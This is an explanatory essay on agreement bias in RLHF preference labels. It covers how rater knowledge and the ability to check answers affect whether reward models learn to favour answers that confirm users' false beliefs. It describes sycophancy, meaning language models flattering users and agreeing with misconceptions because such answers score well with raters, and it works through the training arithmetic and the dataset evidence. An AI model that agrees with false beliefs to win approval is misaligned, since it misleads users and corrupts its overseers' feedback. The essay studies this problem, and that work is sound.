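# How rater expertise and answer verifiability affect agreement bias in preference labels

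## What preference labels are and how agreement enters them

A preference label records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that build chat assistants collect large numbers of these labels from people called raters and use them to train language models, the programs that write the answers. The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Raters favour good answers, but they also tend to favour answers that agree with something they or the user already believe. A model trained on their choices can acquire the same tendency, and researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

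How much harm agreement bias does may depend on what raters know and what they can check. A pharmacist who prefers the answer that matches her own view of a drug dose will usually prefer the right one. Someone who has never heard of the drug lacks that advantage, but he may do just as well if he can look up the dose. People who know a subject also tend to be better at checking claims about it, so the effects of knowing and checking are easy to confuse, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence.

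### From two answers to a trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected hh-rlhf, a widely used public set of preference labels. For the helpfulness part, a crowdworker asked a language model for advice or raised any topic of interest, then picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. The conversation continued from there, typically yielding about four comparisons. Crowdworkers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. A finished label therefore records only which answer won, not whether the rater chose it because it was true or because it sounded sure.

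The labels then serve to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict the raters' choices, usually by the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. When one answer leads by one point, the model predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88%. Bai and colleagues found that the predictions of a reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels matched the crowdworkers' choices very closely. Such a model predicts what raters will choose, including the choices they get wrong.

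In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how this affects agreement. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. In an invented example, the starting model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and every agreeing answer scores one point above every correcting one. Agreement then rises to 54% with β at 1 and to 76% with β at 2. If the scores are reversed, agreement falls to 14% with β at 1. If the starting model hardly ever agrees with the false belief, the same training adds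 little agreement.

The gap in score between agreeing and correcting answers must come from the labels. A mixed pair is two answers to a prompt containing a false belief, one agreeing with the belief and one correcting it. Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons of this kind can change the gap. They also show that its direction depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer, not on the number of pairs in which most raters prefer it. For example, if 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine mixed pairs but only 1% do in a tenth, the average favours correction. A few errors that nearly every rater spots can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for agreement, at least if the reward model fits the labels exactly.

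The same researchers tested how often reward models score agreeing answers above correcting ones. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from increasingly large batches produced more agreement with the error on those prompts and less on the rest.

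Lambert describes RLHF as one of three methods now used at this stage of training. The others are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works in domains where the correctness of an answer can be tested. When a unit test or proof checker determines the reward, a rater's beliefs don't affect it, so preference labels matter most for answers that no such test covers.

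### The user's belief, the rater's belief and the truth

In an example from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a user writes that she thinks the sun looks yellow from space and asks what the assistant thinks. The sun looks white from space. It looks yellow from the ground because the atmosphere scatters blue light more than other colours. The user who writes the prompt and the rater who labels the answers may hold different beliefs, and either belief may be false.

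| User believes | Rater believes | Answer that fits the user's belief | Answer that fits the rater's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | yellow | wrong | wrong |
| yellow | white | wrong | right |
| white | yellow | right | wrong |
| white | white | right | right |

A rater may side with the user, out of tact or because the supportive answer seems more helpful. A rater may also prefer the answer that fits their own belief (belief-matching). When the user and rater share a belief, both motives lead to the same label, so we can't tell from the label which motive produced it. The motives lead to different labels only when the user and rater disagree.

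Shapira and colleagues draw the same distinction and call belief-matching "self-agreement." They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because the rater then holds the user's misconception. In Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, the people who wrote the prompts also labeled the answers.

Agreement bias is a tendency to prefer an answer that agrees with a belief more than its correctness justifies. For example, if a user correctly believes that the sun looks white from space, a rater's preference for the answer that confirms this may involve no bias, because the answer is right. The term is also ambiguous unless one specifies whose belief is meant, because a bias towards the user's belief and a bias towards the rater's belief can push the same label in opposite directions.

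### Expertise and verifiability

Expertise here means prior accuracy, which is how often the belief a rater holds before reading the answers is correct. Credentials are only a rough guide to it. A cardiologist probably knows no more than most people about the colour of the sun in space, while an amateur astronomer without a degree may get nearly every question of that sort right. Prior accuracy therefore depends on both the rater and the kind of question, so a medical degree can raise it on some prompts but not others.

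Raters with the same prior accuracy can still differ in calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated rater who feels 90% sure is right about nine times in ten. She also knows which of her beliefs are shaky and can set them aside when a good answer contradicts them.

Verifiability is how reliably a given rater, with the time and tools available, can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. It depends on the rater's situation as well as the question. A rater with a browser and five minutes can check what colour the sun is, but the same rater without a connection has only the two answers to go on. In the example that Sharma and colleagues give, the false answer claims that NASA's photographs show a white sun because the cameras carry special filters, while the true answer attributes the sun's yellow appearance to the scattering of light.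 Both offer a physical mechanism in an assured tone. A rater who knows no optics and cannot look anything up has to rely on surface cues, which are features such as assertiveness, fluency, length and technical wording that a person can judge without knowing whether the answer is true.

A rater may be able to verify an answer without having accurate prior beliefs about the question, or the reverse. Someone who has never thought about sorting algorithms can run a program and check whether it sorts a list correctly. A historian may have a well-founded belief about a disputed date but no document at hand to check an answer against.

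Raters also do not always check what they could. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They report that the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered with one click.

### Evidence from existing labels

The best-known evidence of agreement bias comes from Sharma and colleagues' reanalysis of hh-rlhf. They drew 15,000 answer pairs at random from the helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, empathetic or authoritative. GPT-4 could also judge the answers alike on a feature. Two of the features were how well an answer agreed with the beliefs the user stated and how well it agreed with those the user implied. The researchers report these as one combined effect because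 they could not reliably estimate the two separately.

They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature shifts the odds of a label while holding the others fixed. Each feature is coded as +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer has more of it. The prior distribution keeps each feature's weight near zero unless the data support a larger one. The fitted model predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of pairs held out from fitting. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, which suggests that the short list of features captures most of what is predictable about these labels.

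Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features of which answer raters preferred. No single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about six percentage points, so if two answers differed only in whether they matched the user's beliefs, raters would prefer the matching one at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so raters gave some credit for agreement in addition to truth. When Sharma and colleagues refitted the model on six different subsets of the data, and again with one feature left out at a time, agreement with the user remained among the strongest predictors, though in some runs an authoritative tone predicted the labels better.

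Six points is a modest effect, but the data are noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A more serious worry is that "all else equal" depends on GPT-4's judgement of what is true. If GPT-4 missed some real differences in accuracy, and users were mostly right, part of the effect of being correct would be counted as an effect of agreeing. Manual checks of GPT-4's judgements and similar results with another model, Claude 2, make careless labelling an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out errors that both models share.

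In a newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the validity of users' claims and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In hh-rlhf, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from raters in five countries. Within hh-rlhf, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

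So much of the lean toward agreement in hh-rlhf seems to come from users' claims being valid, and the regression is probably weaker evidence of bias than it appears. This does not hold in every dataset. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. The three datasets differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these matters. Moral claims are also a poor guide to how raters judge plain matters of fact, such as the colour of the sun.

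Both analyses measure agreement with the user. Neither had a record of what the rater believed or knew, because nobody collected one. In hh-rlhf the rater had written the prompt, so the two beliefs will often have coincided, but crowdworkers were free to ask about things they did not believe, and how often they did so is unknown. The regression therefore cannot show whether raters sided with the user or matched their own beliefs, nor whether better-informed raters would have done less of either. (Sharma and colleagues separated the two roles in another experiment, on common misconceptions.)

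The two views of agreement bias disagree about what a rater's own belief contributes to her choice. On the first view, an informed rater's belief is evidence about which answer is true, so her label adds knowledge that the answers alone do not supply, and a label that follows her belief will usually be good. The second view focuses on raters who cannot check the answers and rely on agreement, confidence and fluency instead. On this view, a rater may prefer the answer that matches her belief because she has no other way to judge whether it is true.

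## The view that informed raters' belief-matching tracks the truth

The case for informed raters is based on the fact that people who cannot check a report, and do not know how reliable its source is, have good reason to trust it more when it fits what they already believe.

The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, built a model of the news market on this reasoning to explain why outlets slant their reports towards what their audience believes. Much like a rater, the reader in their model has to judge a source by its content without knowing whether the content is true.

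### How readers judge a source they cannot check

One of their examples is a newspaper report that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper probably had poor information or misjudged the evidence. Her inference is reasonable because poor sources contradict the truth more often than good ones. If she is probably right about cold fusion, a report that contradicts her is more likely to come from a poor source.

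In the model, a claim is either true or false, and the reader gives it a probability θ of being true, which is above one half. The newspaper may be a high-quality one, which always learns the truth and prints it, or a normal one, whose information is right with probability π. The reader does not know which kind she is reading. If normal papers print whatever their information indicates, she can compare how likely each kind is to confirm the claim:

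P(confirms | high-quality) / P(confirms | normal) = θ / (θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π))

This ratio is above 1 whenever the reader thinks the claim is more likely true than false, and it rises with θ. A confirming report therefore improves her opinion of the paper, and improves it more the surer she already was.

Suppose a reader initially thinks a paper is equally likely to be high-quality or normal, and that normal papers are right 70% of the time. If she is 90% sure of the claim, a confirming report raises her estimate that the paper is high-quality from 50% to 58%, while a contradicting report lowers it to 23%. If she is only 60% sure, a confirming report raises it to 53% and a contradicting one lowers it to 47%. In the first case, the contradicting report also lowers her confidence in the claim from 90% to 61%, so she can learn from a report and think less of its source at the same time.

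Newspapers want readers to think they are high-quality, because their future profits depend on it. When readers never find out the truth, this makes honest reporting unstable. With θ at 0.6 and π at 0.7, readers expect a high-quality paper to confirm the claim 60% of the time but an honest normal paper only 54% of the time. A normal paper can improve its reputation by confirming the claim now and then against its own information. The incentive disappears once normal papers confirm as often as readers expect high-quality ones to, since neither report then gives any clue to quality. To reach that point, a normal paper must misreport this share of the information that contradicts its readers:

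(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π)

In the example this comes to 13%. It rises to 20% if readers are 65% sure of the claim, and falls to 5% if they are 60% sure but normal papers are right 90% of the time. Without feedback, the model has more than one equilibrium. The formula describes the most informative one and assumes that θ is below π, so that the paper's information is still worth having. Readers in the model want only the truth and papers want only profit. The papers still slant their reports, and under some conditions everyone would be better off if they stopped.

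Gentzkow and Shapiro then let readers learn the truth, with some probability, after the report appears. High-quality papers never make mistakes, so a paper that turns out to be wrong must be normal. If readers are certain to learn the truth, a normal paper therefore does best to print whatever it thinks most likely. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that slant falls as this feedback becomes more likely, and that it stops altogether above some threshold short of certainty. The threshold can be quite low. Suppose three papers in ten are high-quality, reputation translates directly into profit, papers have no initial leaning of their own, and the other numbers are as before. Slant then stops once readers learn the truth about 25% of the time. If readers are 65% sure of the claim, the threshold is about 34%.

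Feedback also changes how readers treat surprises. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a plain-language account of the work, points out that a surprising report increases readers' trust in the source if it proves true. When normal papers suppress some unwelcome news, such a report increases trust more than an expected one that proves true, because normal papers print such reports less often.

There is plenty of evidence that people rate sources by how well they fit their own beliefs. In a 2002 American survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives thought they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, against less than 15% of liberals. More than 35% of liberals thought the same of National Public Radio, against less than 20% of conservatives. Gentzkow and Shapiro also cite a 1979 experiment in which people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and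 better done when the results supported their own view. They note that a reader who reasons correctly would do the same, though psychologists often take the result as a sign of bias.

This evidence doesn't show whether raters are reasoning or just like to hear that they are right, since both would produce the same ratings. The evidence on feedback is more useful, because a taste for welcome news should produce slant even where the truth comes out quickly. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the betting odds on American football games from 1994 to 2000 with the winners picked by the *New York Times* sports editors. The editors picked the Giants somewhat more often than the average team and the Jets somewhat less often, so they did not favour the New York teams overall. Weather forecasters, who find out within a day whether they were right, also give very accurate probabilities. When they forecast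 a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Stock analysts' earnings forecasts are more optimistic for companies with volatile earnings, where a slanted forecast is harder to spot.

Each of these findings has another possible explanation. People act on weather forecasts, which may make them want accuracy more than comfort, and the researcher who studied the analysts thought they were courting companies for access to information. The evidence also concerns what sources publish, not how readers rate them, so it only indirectly supports the prediction about raters' feedback.

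### From readers to raters

A rater has two reports instead of one, and in a mixed pair they contradict each other. If she has no reason to think either answer more reliable, the two assertions cancel out and leave her belief unchanged. If she is 90% sure of the claim and well calibrated, she will be right 90% of the time by choosing the answer that fits her belief, and no other rule would do better. Unlike the newspaper reader, she does not have to infer anything about the quality of the source.

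If the model is right, raters who cannot check answers will prefer those that fit their own beliefs, and will do so more consistently the surer they are. Their beliefs should matter less once they have independent evidence. Both effects favor accurate labels when the raters are informed, because their firmest beliefs will mostly be true and evidence will correct some of the false ones.

The language model's position is similar to the newspaper's. It has no reputation to protect, but training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and if raters can't discover the truth, answers that fit their beliefs will tend to score highest. In the news model, slant grows with the strength of the audience's belief. Similarly, a language model would drift furthest towards the beliefs its raters hold most firmly. A developer might want this when pharmacists are rating answers about drug doses.

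The comparison is weakest on timing. A newspaper can lose its reputation when the truth emerges a week after publication, but evidence that emerges after a rater has chosen doesn't change her label unless somebody goes back and corrects it. Feedback in the news model is also perfect, whereas a rater who looks up a dose may find an unreliable website.

Gentzkow and Shapiro find that competition between newspapers reduces slant because rivals expose errors. In their model, the rivals know the truth for certain before they publish, whereas jointly owned papers back each other up. The correcting answer in a mixed pair does not provide the same check as a rival newspaper. Both answers often come from the same language model, and the rater has no assurance that the answer correcting the claim is based on better information than the one affirming it. She may still learn from a good explanation,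 but only if she can recognise that it is good.

In the news model, when a newspaper's readers are evenly split between opposite beliefs, any slant that pleases one half loses the trust of the other, and even a small chance of feedback makes honest reporting the newspaper's best strategy. Raters' mistakes should cancel out in a similar way when they point in opposite directions. They won't cancel out for common misconceptions, because nearly everyone who is wrong is wrong in the same direction.

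Raters also have beliefs about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. Knowing pharmacology helps a rater judge whether an answer about a drug is true, but it gives her no obvious advantage in judging what the language model can do.

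### When a belief and a check disagree

A model invented here for illustration helps separate the effects of knowing and checking. A rater compares two answers, exactly one of which is right. Her belief favors the right answer with probability q, her prior accuracy. When she examines the answers, she judges the right one correct with probability v, their verifiability for her. The belief and the check are independent, so a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely.

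When her belief and the check agree, a well-calibrated rater chooses the answer they both favour, and when they disagree, she follows whichever is more reliable. Her labels therefore always match the more reliable of the two, so their accuracy is max(q, v).

| Prior accuracy (q) | Reliability of the check (v) | Accuracy of her labels | Share of her wrong beliefs that she sides with | Share of all labels that favour a wrong belief of hers |
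|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 60% | all | 40% |
| 90% | 55% | 90% | all | 10% |
| 60% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |

When the check is poor, both raters side with their own belief every time it is wrong. The better-informed rater's labels are more accurate only because her beliefs are wrong on 10% of items instead of 40%. When the check is good, either rater sides with a wrong belief only if the check also misleads her, which happens on 5% of the items where her belief is wrong. Expertise therefore makes wrong beliefs rarer, and a good check makes raters less likely to follow the wrong beliefs they still have.

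With the good check, the two raters' labels are equally accurate, but their errors differ. For the rater with 60% prior accuracy, 40% of errors come from keeping a wrong belief and 60% from giving up a right one. For the rater with 90% prior accuracy, the figures are 10% and 90%. A developer who looked only at total accuracy would see no benefit from hiring the better-informed rater, but her labels contain a quarter as many of the errors that teach a language model to confirm raters' misconceptions.

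Raising v from 55% to 85% improves the less informed rater's labels from 60% to 85% accuracy but does nothing for the informed rater, who is still better off trusting her own belief. The model somewhat understates the value of checking, because it assumes that every check is equally convincing. If half of all searches turned up a decisive source and the other half turned up nothing useful, a rater who always followed the search would be right 75% of the time. But people usually know when they have found a decisive source, so the informed rater can follow the source when she has one and her belief when she doesn't, which raises her accuracy from 90% to 95%.

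All this depends on the rater knowing how reliable her beliefs are. Suppose she is right 60% of the time but thinks she is right 90% of the time, and the check is 80% reliable. She will follow her belief whenever the two disagree, so her labels will be 60% accurate instead of 80%. A better check will not help until its reliability passes 90%, when she will start to follow it and her accuracy will jump from 60% to over 90%. Too little confidence can also reduce accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time but thinks she is right 60% of the time would follow the same 80% check, and her labels would be 80% accurate instead of 90%.

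Calibration helps even more when a rater can tell which of her beliefs are reliable. A rater might be 95% accurate on half of the questions and 55% accurate on the rest, for an average of 75%. If she also has a check that is 80% accurate, but doesn't know which questions she is good at, she does best to follow the check on every question. If she does know, she can follow her own belief on those questions and the check on the rest, which makes her labels 87.5% accurate. A specialist who knows which questions fall outside her expertise might therefore be more useful than her average accuracy suggests. The argument for informed raters requires real specialists to be at least roughly that well calibrated, and whether they are is an empirical question.

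### Where informed beliefs are least reliable

The assumption that beliefs and checks are independent is probably too generous, because people often choose sources they already trust and may read ambiguous evidence in light of what they believe. For the rater with 90% prior accuracy, a check that is 95% accurate overall could be right 98% of the time when her belief is right but only 68% of the time when it is wrong. Her labels would then match 32% of her wrong beliefs instead of 5%, but their overall accuracy would not change. To detect the problem, a developer would have to look separately at the items where she started out wrong.

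A similar difficulty affects prior accuracy. Mixed pairs arise only from prompts that contain a false belief, and raters may share false beliefs that are common among users. Suppose a specialist is right on 90% of questions overall, but one question in ten concerns a popular misconception, and she is right on only half of those. If all the mixed pairs come from the misconceptions, her prior accuracy on the labels that matter most for agreement bias is 50%, far below the 90% that a general test of her knowledge would show.

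It could also work in her favour. Specialists often hear the same mistakes from the public, and correcting them is part of the job. A doctor may be better at recognising a popular myth about antibiotics than at answering an obscure question about them. Her prior accuracy on mixed pairs would then be higher than on medical questions in general. Which effect is larger depends on whether her profession shares the false beliefs in the prompts, so we cannot settle it by reasoning alone.

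The hopeful view depends mainly on informed raters being right on the particular questions where users are wrong. The raters can still favor answers that match their beliefs. If a hundred pharmacists had all learned the same outdated dose, their labels would be very consistent and would train the reward model to favor that dose.

### How raters' beliefs reach the reward model

A language model learns from many raters at once, so what matters for training is how their beliefs combine. Shapira and colleagues call the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer the mixed-pair bias statistic. If P is the probability that a rater drawn from the pool prefers the agreeing answer in a particular mixed pair, the statistic for a prompt is:

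B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the reward model can fit the raters' choice probabilities exactly, B equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers, so a positive B favours agreement.

Either tact towards the user or self-agreement can make B positive, but only self-agreement depends on what the rater knows about the subject. Suppose that a share m of raters holds the user's misconception, the rest know the truth, and everyone chooses the answer that fits their own belief 90% of the time. The agreeing answer then wins with probability 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m). It wins 34% of comparisons at m = 0.3 (B = −0.66) and 58% at m = 0.6 (B = 0.32), and B changes sign at m = 0.5. When most raters know the truth, belief-matching therefore trains the reward model to score the correction higher, even though raters with the misconception choose the answer that fits their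 belief as often as the others do.

The result is different if the raters who don't hold the misconception have no opinion and can only guess. The agreeing answer then wins with probability 0.9m + 0.5(1 − m), which is above one half however few raters hold the misconception. At m = 0.1, it wins 54% of comparisons, because the guesses of the other 90% of raters split evenly and the misinformed 10% decide which answer wins more often. (In practice, raters with no opinion may rely on surface cues instead of guessing.) The hopeful view therefore requires some of the other raters to know the right answer or be able to find it, even if few raters are misinformed.

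Training can turn these modest tilts into large changes. The earlier starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. If every mixed pair on the prompt has the same win rate, the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, with the strength β set at 5, raises agreement to 68% when the agreeing answer wins 58% of comparisons and to 49% when it wins 54%. Agreement falls below 2% when the agreeing answer wins only 34%.

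Real reward models don't fit raters' choices exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that if a reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs have an average error of ε, and the true and predicted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, then the score gap in favour of agreement is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With an average error of two percentage points and all probabilities between 10% and 90%, the subtracted term is 0.22. The gap is then certain to be positive where agreement wins 58% of comparisons but not where it wins 54%, so an imperfect reward model might favour the correction in the second case. Under very strong training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores may also come to dominate even when the average score favours correction.

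The same arithmetic gives some support to Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that agreement bias is worst when people label answers to their own prompts. A rater who sincerely wrote a false belief into the prompt holds that belief, so m is effectively 1 and the agreeing answer wins 90% of the time. If independent raters label the same pair and 30% of them share the misconception, the agreeing answer wins 34% of the time. Expertise offers little protection when people rate their own prompts. A specialist will write fewer prompts containing false beliefs about her subject, but when she sincerely writes one, she is by definition wrong about it when she labels the answers.

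Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide the closest measurements of this tilt in real labels. They used a language model to flag answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In about 15% of comparisons in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, exactly one of the two answers had this fault. Their figures imply that raters chose the faulty answer in 58% of such comparisons, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and about 50% in Community Alignment. They also used the model to flag answers that strongly challenged a valid claim. When exactly one answer did so, raters chose the other one 59% of the time in hh-rlhf, 74% in Chatbot Arena and about 60% in Community Alignment.

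If raters' beliefs tracked the truth closely, raters should prefer agreement when the user is right and disagreement when the user is wrong. In Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, raters did at least favour agreement more when the user was right. In hh-rlhf, they favoured it by almost the same margin whether the user was right or wrong. We would expect the hh-rlhf result from people who rate answers to their own prompts, mostly believe what they wrote and rarely check, but also from people who simply like supportive answers.

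These figures are rough. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three graders on the first kind of fault, any two of them agreed on only 71 to 78% of answers, and errors in the flags would make a real difference between warranted and unwarranted agreement harder to detect. The claims include moral and personal ones as well as factual ones, and the answers in a pair differ in many ways besides how agreeable they are. In a smaller set of labels from American raters in Community Alignment, limited to factual claims that the grader judged invalid, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 29.3% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.2%. That gap is larger than in the dataset overall, but it rests on 375 comparisons from only about 125 separate choices.

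Even a precise win rate is compatible with very different beliefs among raters. A figure of 58% could mean that about 60% of raters hold the misconception and the rest know better, or that about 20% hold it and the rest are guessing. In the first pool, most raters would have to accept from a check that they are wrong, which will be hard if they are overconfident. In the second, most have no false belief to overcome, so even a modest check might change their choices.

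Adding specialists would work in either pool, and it may not take many. If they choose the correcting answer 95% of the time, they need to supply just over 15% of the labels on such a pair to bring the agreeing answer's win rate below 50%. If they share the misconception enough to choose the correcting answer only 60% of the time, they need to supply about 44%.

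## The view that raters who cannot check fall back on agreement, confidence and fluency

Suppose a user writes that old windows are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows, and asks how long this takes. One answer agrees and explains that glass is an extremely stiff liquid that sags over centuries. The other corrects him, explaining that glass does not measurably flow at room temperature and that old panes are uneven because of how glassmakers made them. A rater who has never thought about window glass has no belief of her own to compare the answers with, and she has to choose one even if she has no time to look the question up.

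The second view of agreement bias is that a rater who cannot check the answers chooses between them by answering an easier question instead. She may consider which answer fits what the user thinks or what she half remembers from school, which sounds more confident, or which reads better.

### How an easier question replaces a hard one

She has to choose the better answer, which for a question like this one depends mostly on which answer is true. She reads both and cannot tell. But she has noticed, without trying, that one answer agrees with the user while the other contradicts him, and that one is brisk and certain while the other is full of qualifications. These impressions favour one of the answers, so she picks it. Her label does not show whether she relied on those impressions or consulted a physicist.

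Psychologists call this attribute substitution. People often don't notice themselves doing it, because the easy judgement feels like an answer to the hard question. The rater may sincerely believe that she chose the more accurate answer, so asking her why she chose it may not reveal what happened. She is less likely to substitute if she remembers a relevant fact, or notices that she is about to choose on tone alone and distrusts the impulse.

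On this view, agreement with the rater's beliefs is one cue among several. A belief can influence her label even if it is poorly founded, because it comes to mind easily. A rumour she has heard many times may therefore count as much as something she has studied.

Both views predict that raters who cannot check will prefer answers that fit their beliefs, so finding this preference doesn't help us decide between them. They differ on raters who have no belief about the question. If raters only match answers to their beliefs, these raters should be indifferent between two answers that differ only in tone, but if raters substitute surface cues for checking, they should prefer the more confident answer. Substitution also predicts that these cues will have the most influence on the questions that are hardest to check, and the least where raters can see which answer is right.

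Raters with no belief could decide many mixed pairs. If they guess, as in the earlier example, a misinformed 10% of raters is enough to give the agreeing answer 54% of comparisons. If they instead pick the more assertive answer 65% of the time, the agreeing answer wins about 68% of comparisons when it is the more assertive one, but only about 41% when the correction is. Surface cues can therefore work for or against agreement, and they do most harm when the agreeing answers are firm and the corrections hesitant.

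### Why workers repeat their supervisor's opinion

Relying on an evaluator's opinion also changes how the people being evaluated behave. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) argues that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm rewards them based on a subjective assessment. He derives this incentive from the firm's need to make workers exert effort, so it doesn't depend on supervisors enjoying flattery.

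For example, suppose a manager asks an analyst whether a product will sell, when success and failure are equally likely. His research gives the right answer 80% of the time, her own view is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. She can't see how hard he works, so she pays him a bonus if his report matches her view. If he has no idea what she thinks, honest research earns him the bonus 62% of the time and a blind guess earns it 50% of the time, so the bonus encourages him to work. But suppose he can correctly guess her view from her remarks 70% of the time. He is then more likely to earn the bonus if he reports his guess about her view whenever it conflicts with his research, but his reports are right 58% of the time instead of 80%.

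Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. The incentive to conform makes the firm less efficient even when workers don't mind risk, and it probably leads to more centralised decisions.

In RLHF, the rater is in the supervisor's position and the language model is in the worker's, though the model doesn't have to intend to please anyone. The prompt often contains a strong hint about the rater's opinion, because it may state the user's belief and the user is sometimes also the rater. A firm can switch to fixed salaries, but RLHF has nothing to train on without the raters' judgements. A developer can only train less strongly or find a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the rater's opinion.

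Prendergast's argument applies even when the supervisor judges well. The manager in the example is right more often than not, but the analyst's reports still get worse because her opinion replaces his better information. Similarly, a language model that could have given the right answer may learn to give the rater's answer instead. This could happen even with well-informed raters when the model has better information than they do.

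### Confidence when nobody knows who is right

There is good evidence that confidence sways people who have little other information. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. They also thought that he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often. Price and Stone attribute this to a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were, if anything, more inclined to prefer the overconfident advisor, so laziness doesn't seem to fully explain the preference.

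Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether this preference persists when people can find out how accurate an advisor is. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each estimate, they received advice from a fictional advisor and could revise their answer. The researchers set the advisor's confidence at about 95% or about 30%, independently of whether the advice was right. Each advisor was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five.

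Participants who never learned how accurate the advice was moved 93% of the way from their first estimate to the advice when the advisor was confident, and 60% of the way when the advisor was not. The accuracy of the advice made no difference. Participants who learned how accurate it was after each photograph, at no cost, moved 82% of the way towards the advice of accurate advisors and 53% of the way towards that of inaccurate ones, and confidence no longer had a significant effect. They also gave their lowest credibility ratings to advisors who were confident and wrong.

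A third group could buy the same feedback for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. They bought it about 32% of the time when the advisor was unconfident and about 13% of the time when the advisor was confident. Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisors and 42% towards unconfident ones. The advisor's confidence made no difference among those who did buy, but because they chose to buy, they may have been more careful people to begin with.

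This result complicates the idea of verifiability because it suggests that an answer's tone can affect whether a rater checks it. A browser doesn't help a rater who leaves it closed because a false answer sounds assured. The participants' behavior may have been reasonable, since someone who presumes that confident advisors are usually right has less to gain from paying to check them.

The feedback in this experiment also differs from a rater's check. Participants learned about an advisor's record after they gave their final estimate and could use it only for the next photograph, whereas a rater needs to know whether the answer in front of her is right. We can't tell from this study how far a quick search would weaken the influence of tone on a single choice.

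### Whether knowledge protects against fluency

Fluency is the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Repeating a statement often increases its fluency, and people tend to judge repeated statements truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found this effect even for statements about things their participants knew. Psychologists had long assumed that it applied only when people didn't already know the answer.

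If this holds for raters, expertise will protect them less than the first view suggests. It could also favor the user's belief even when the rater doesn't share it. In a mixed pair, the agreeing answer repeats a false claim that the rater has just read in the prompt, so the claim may feel more familiar. This is a conjecture, since the experiments used isolated statements, and a correction often repeats the false claim to deny it.

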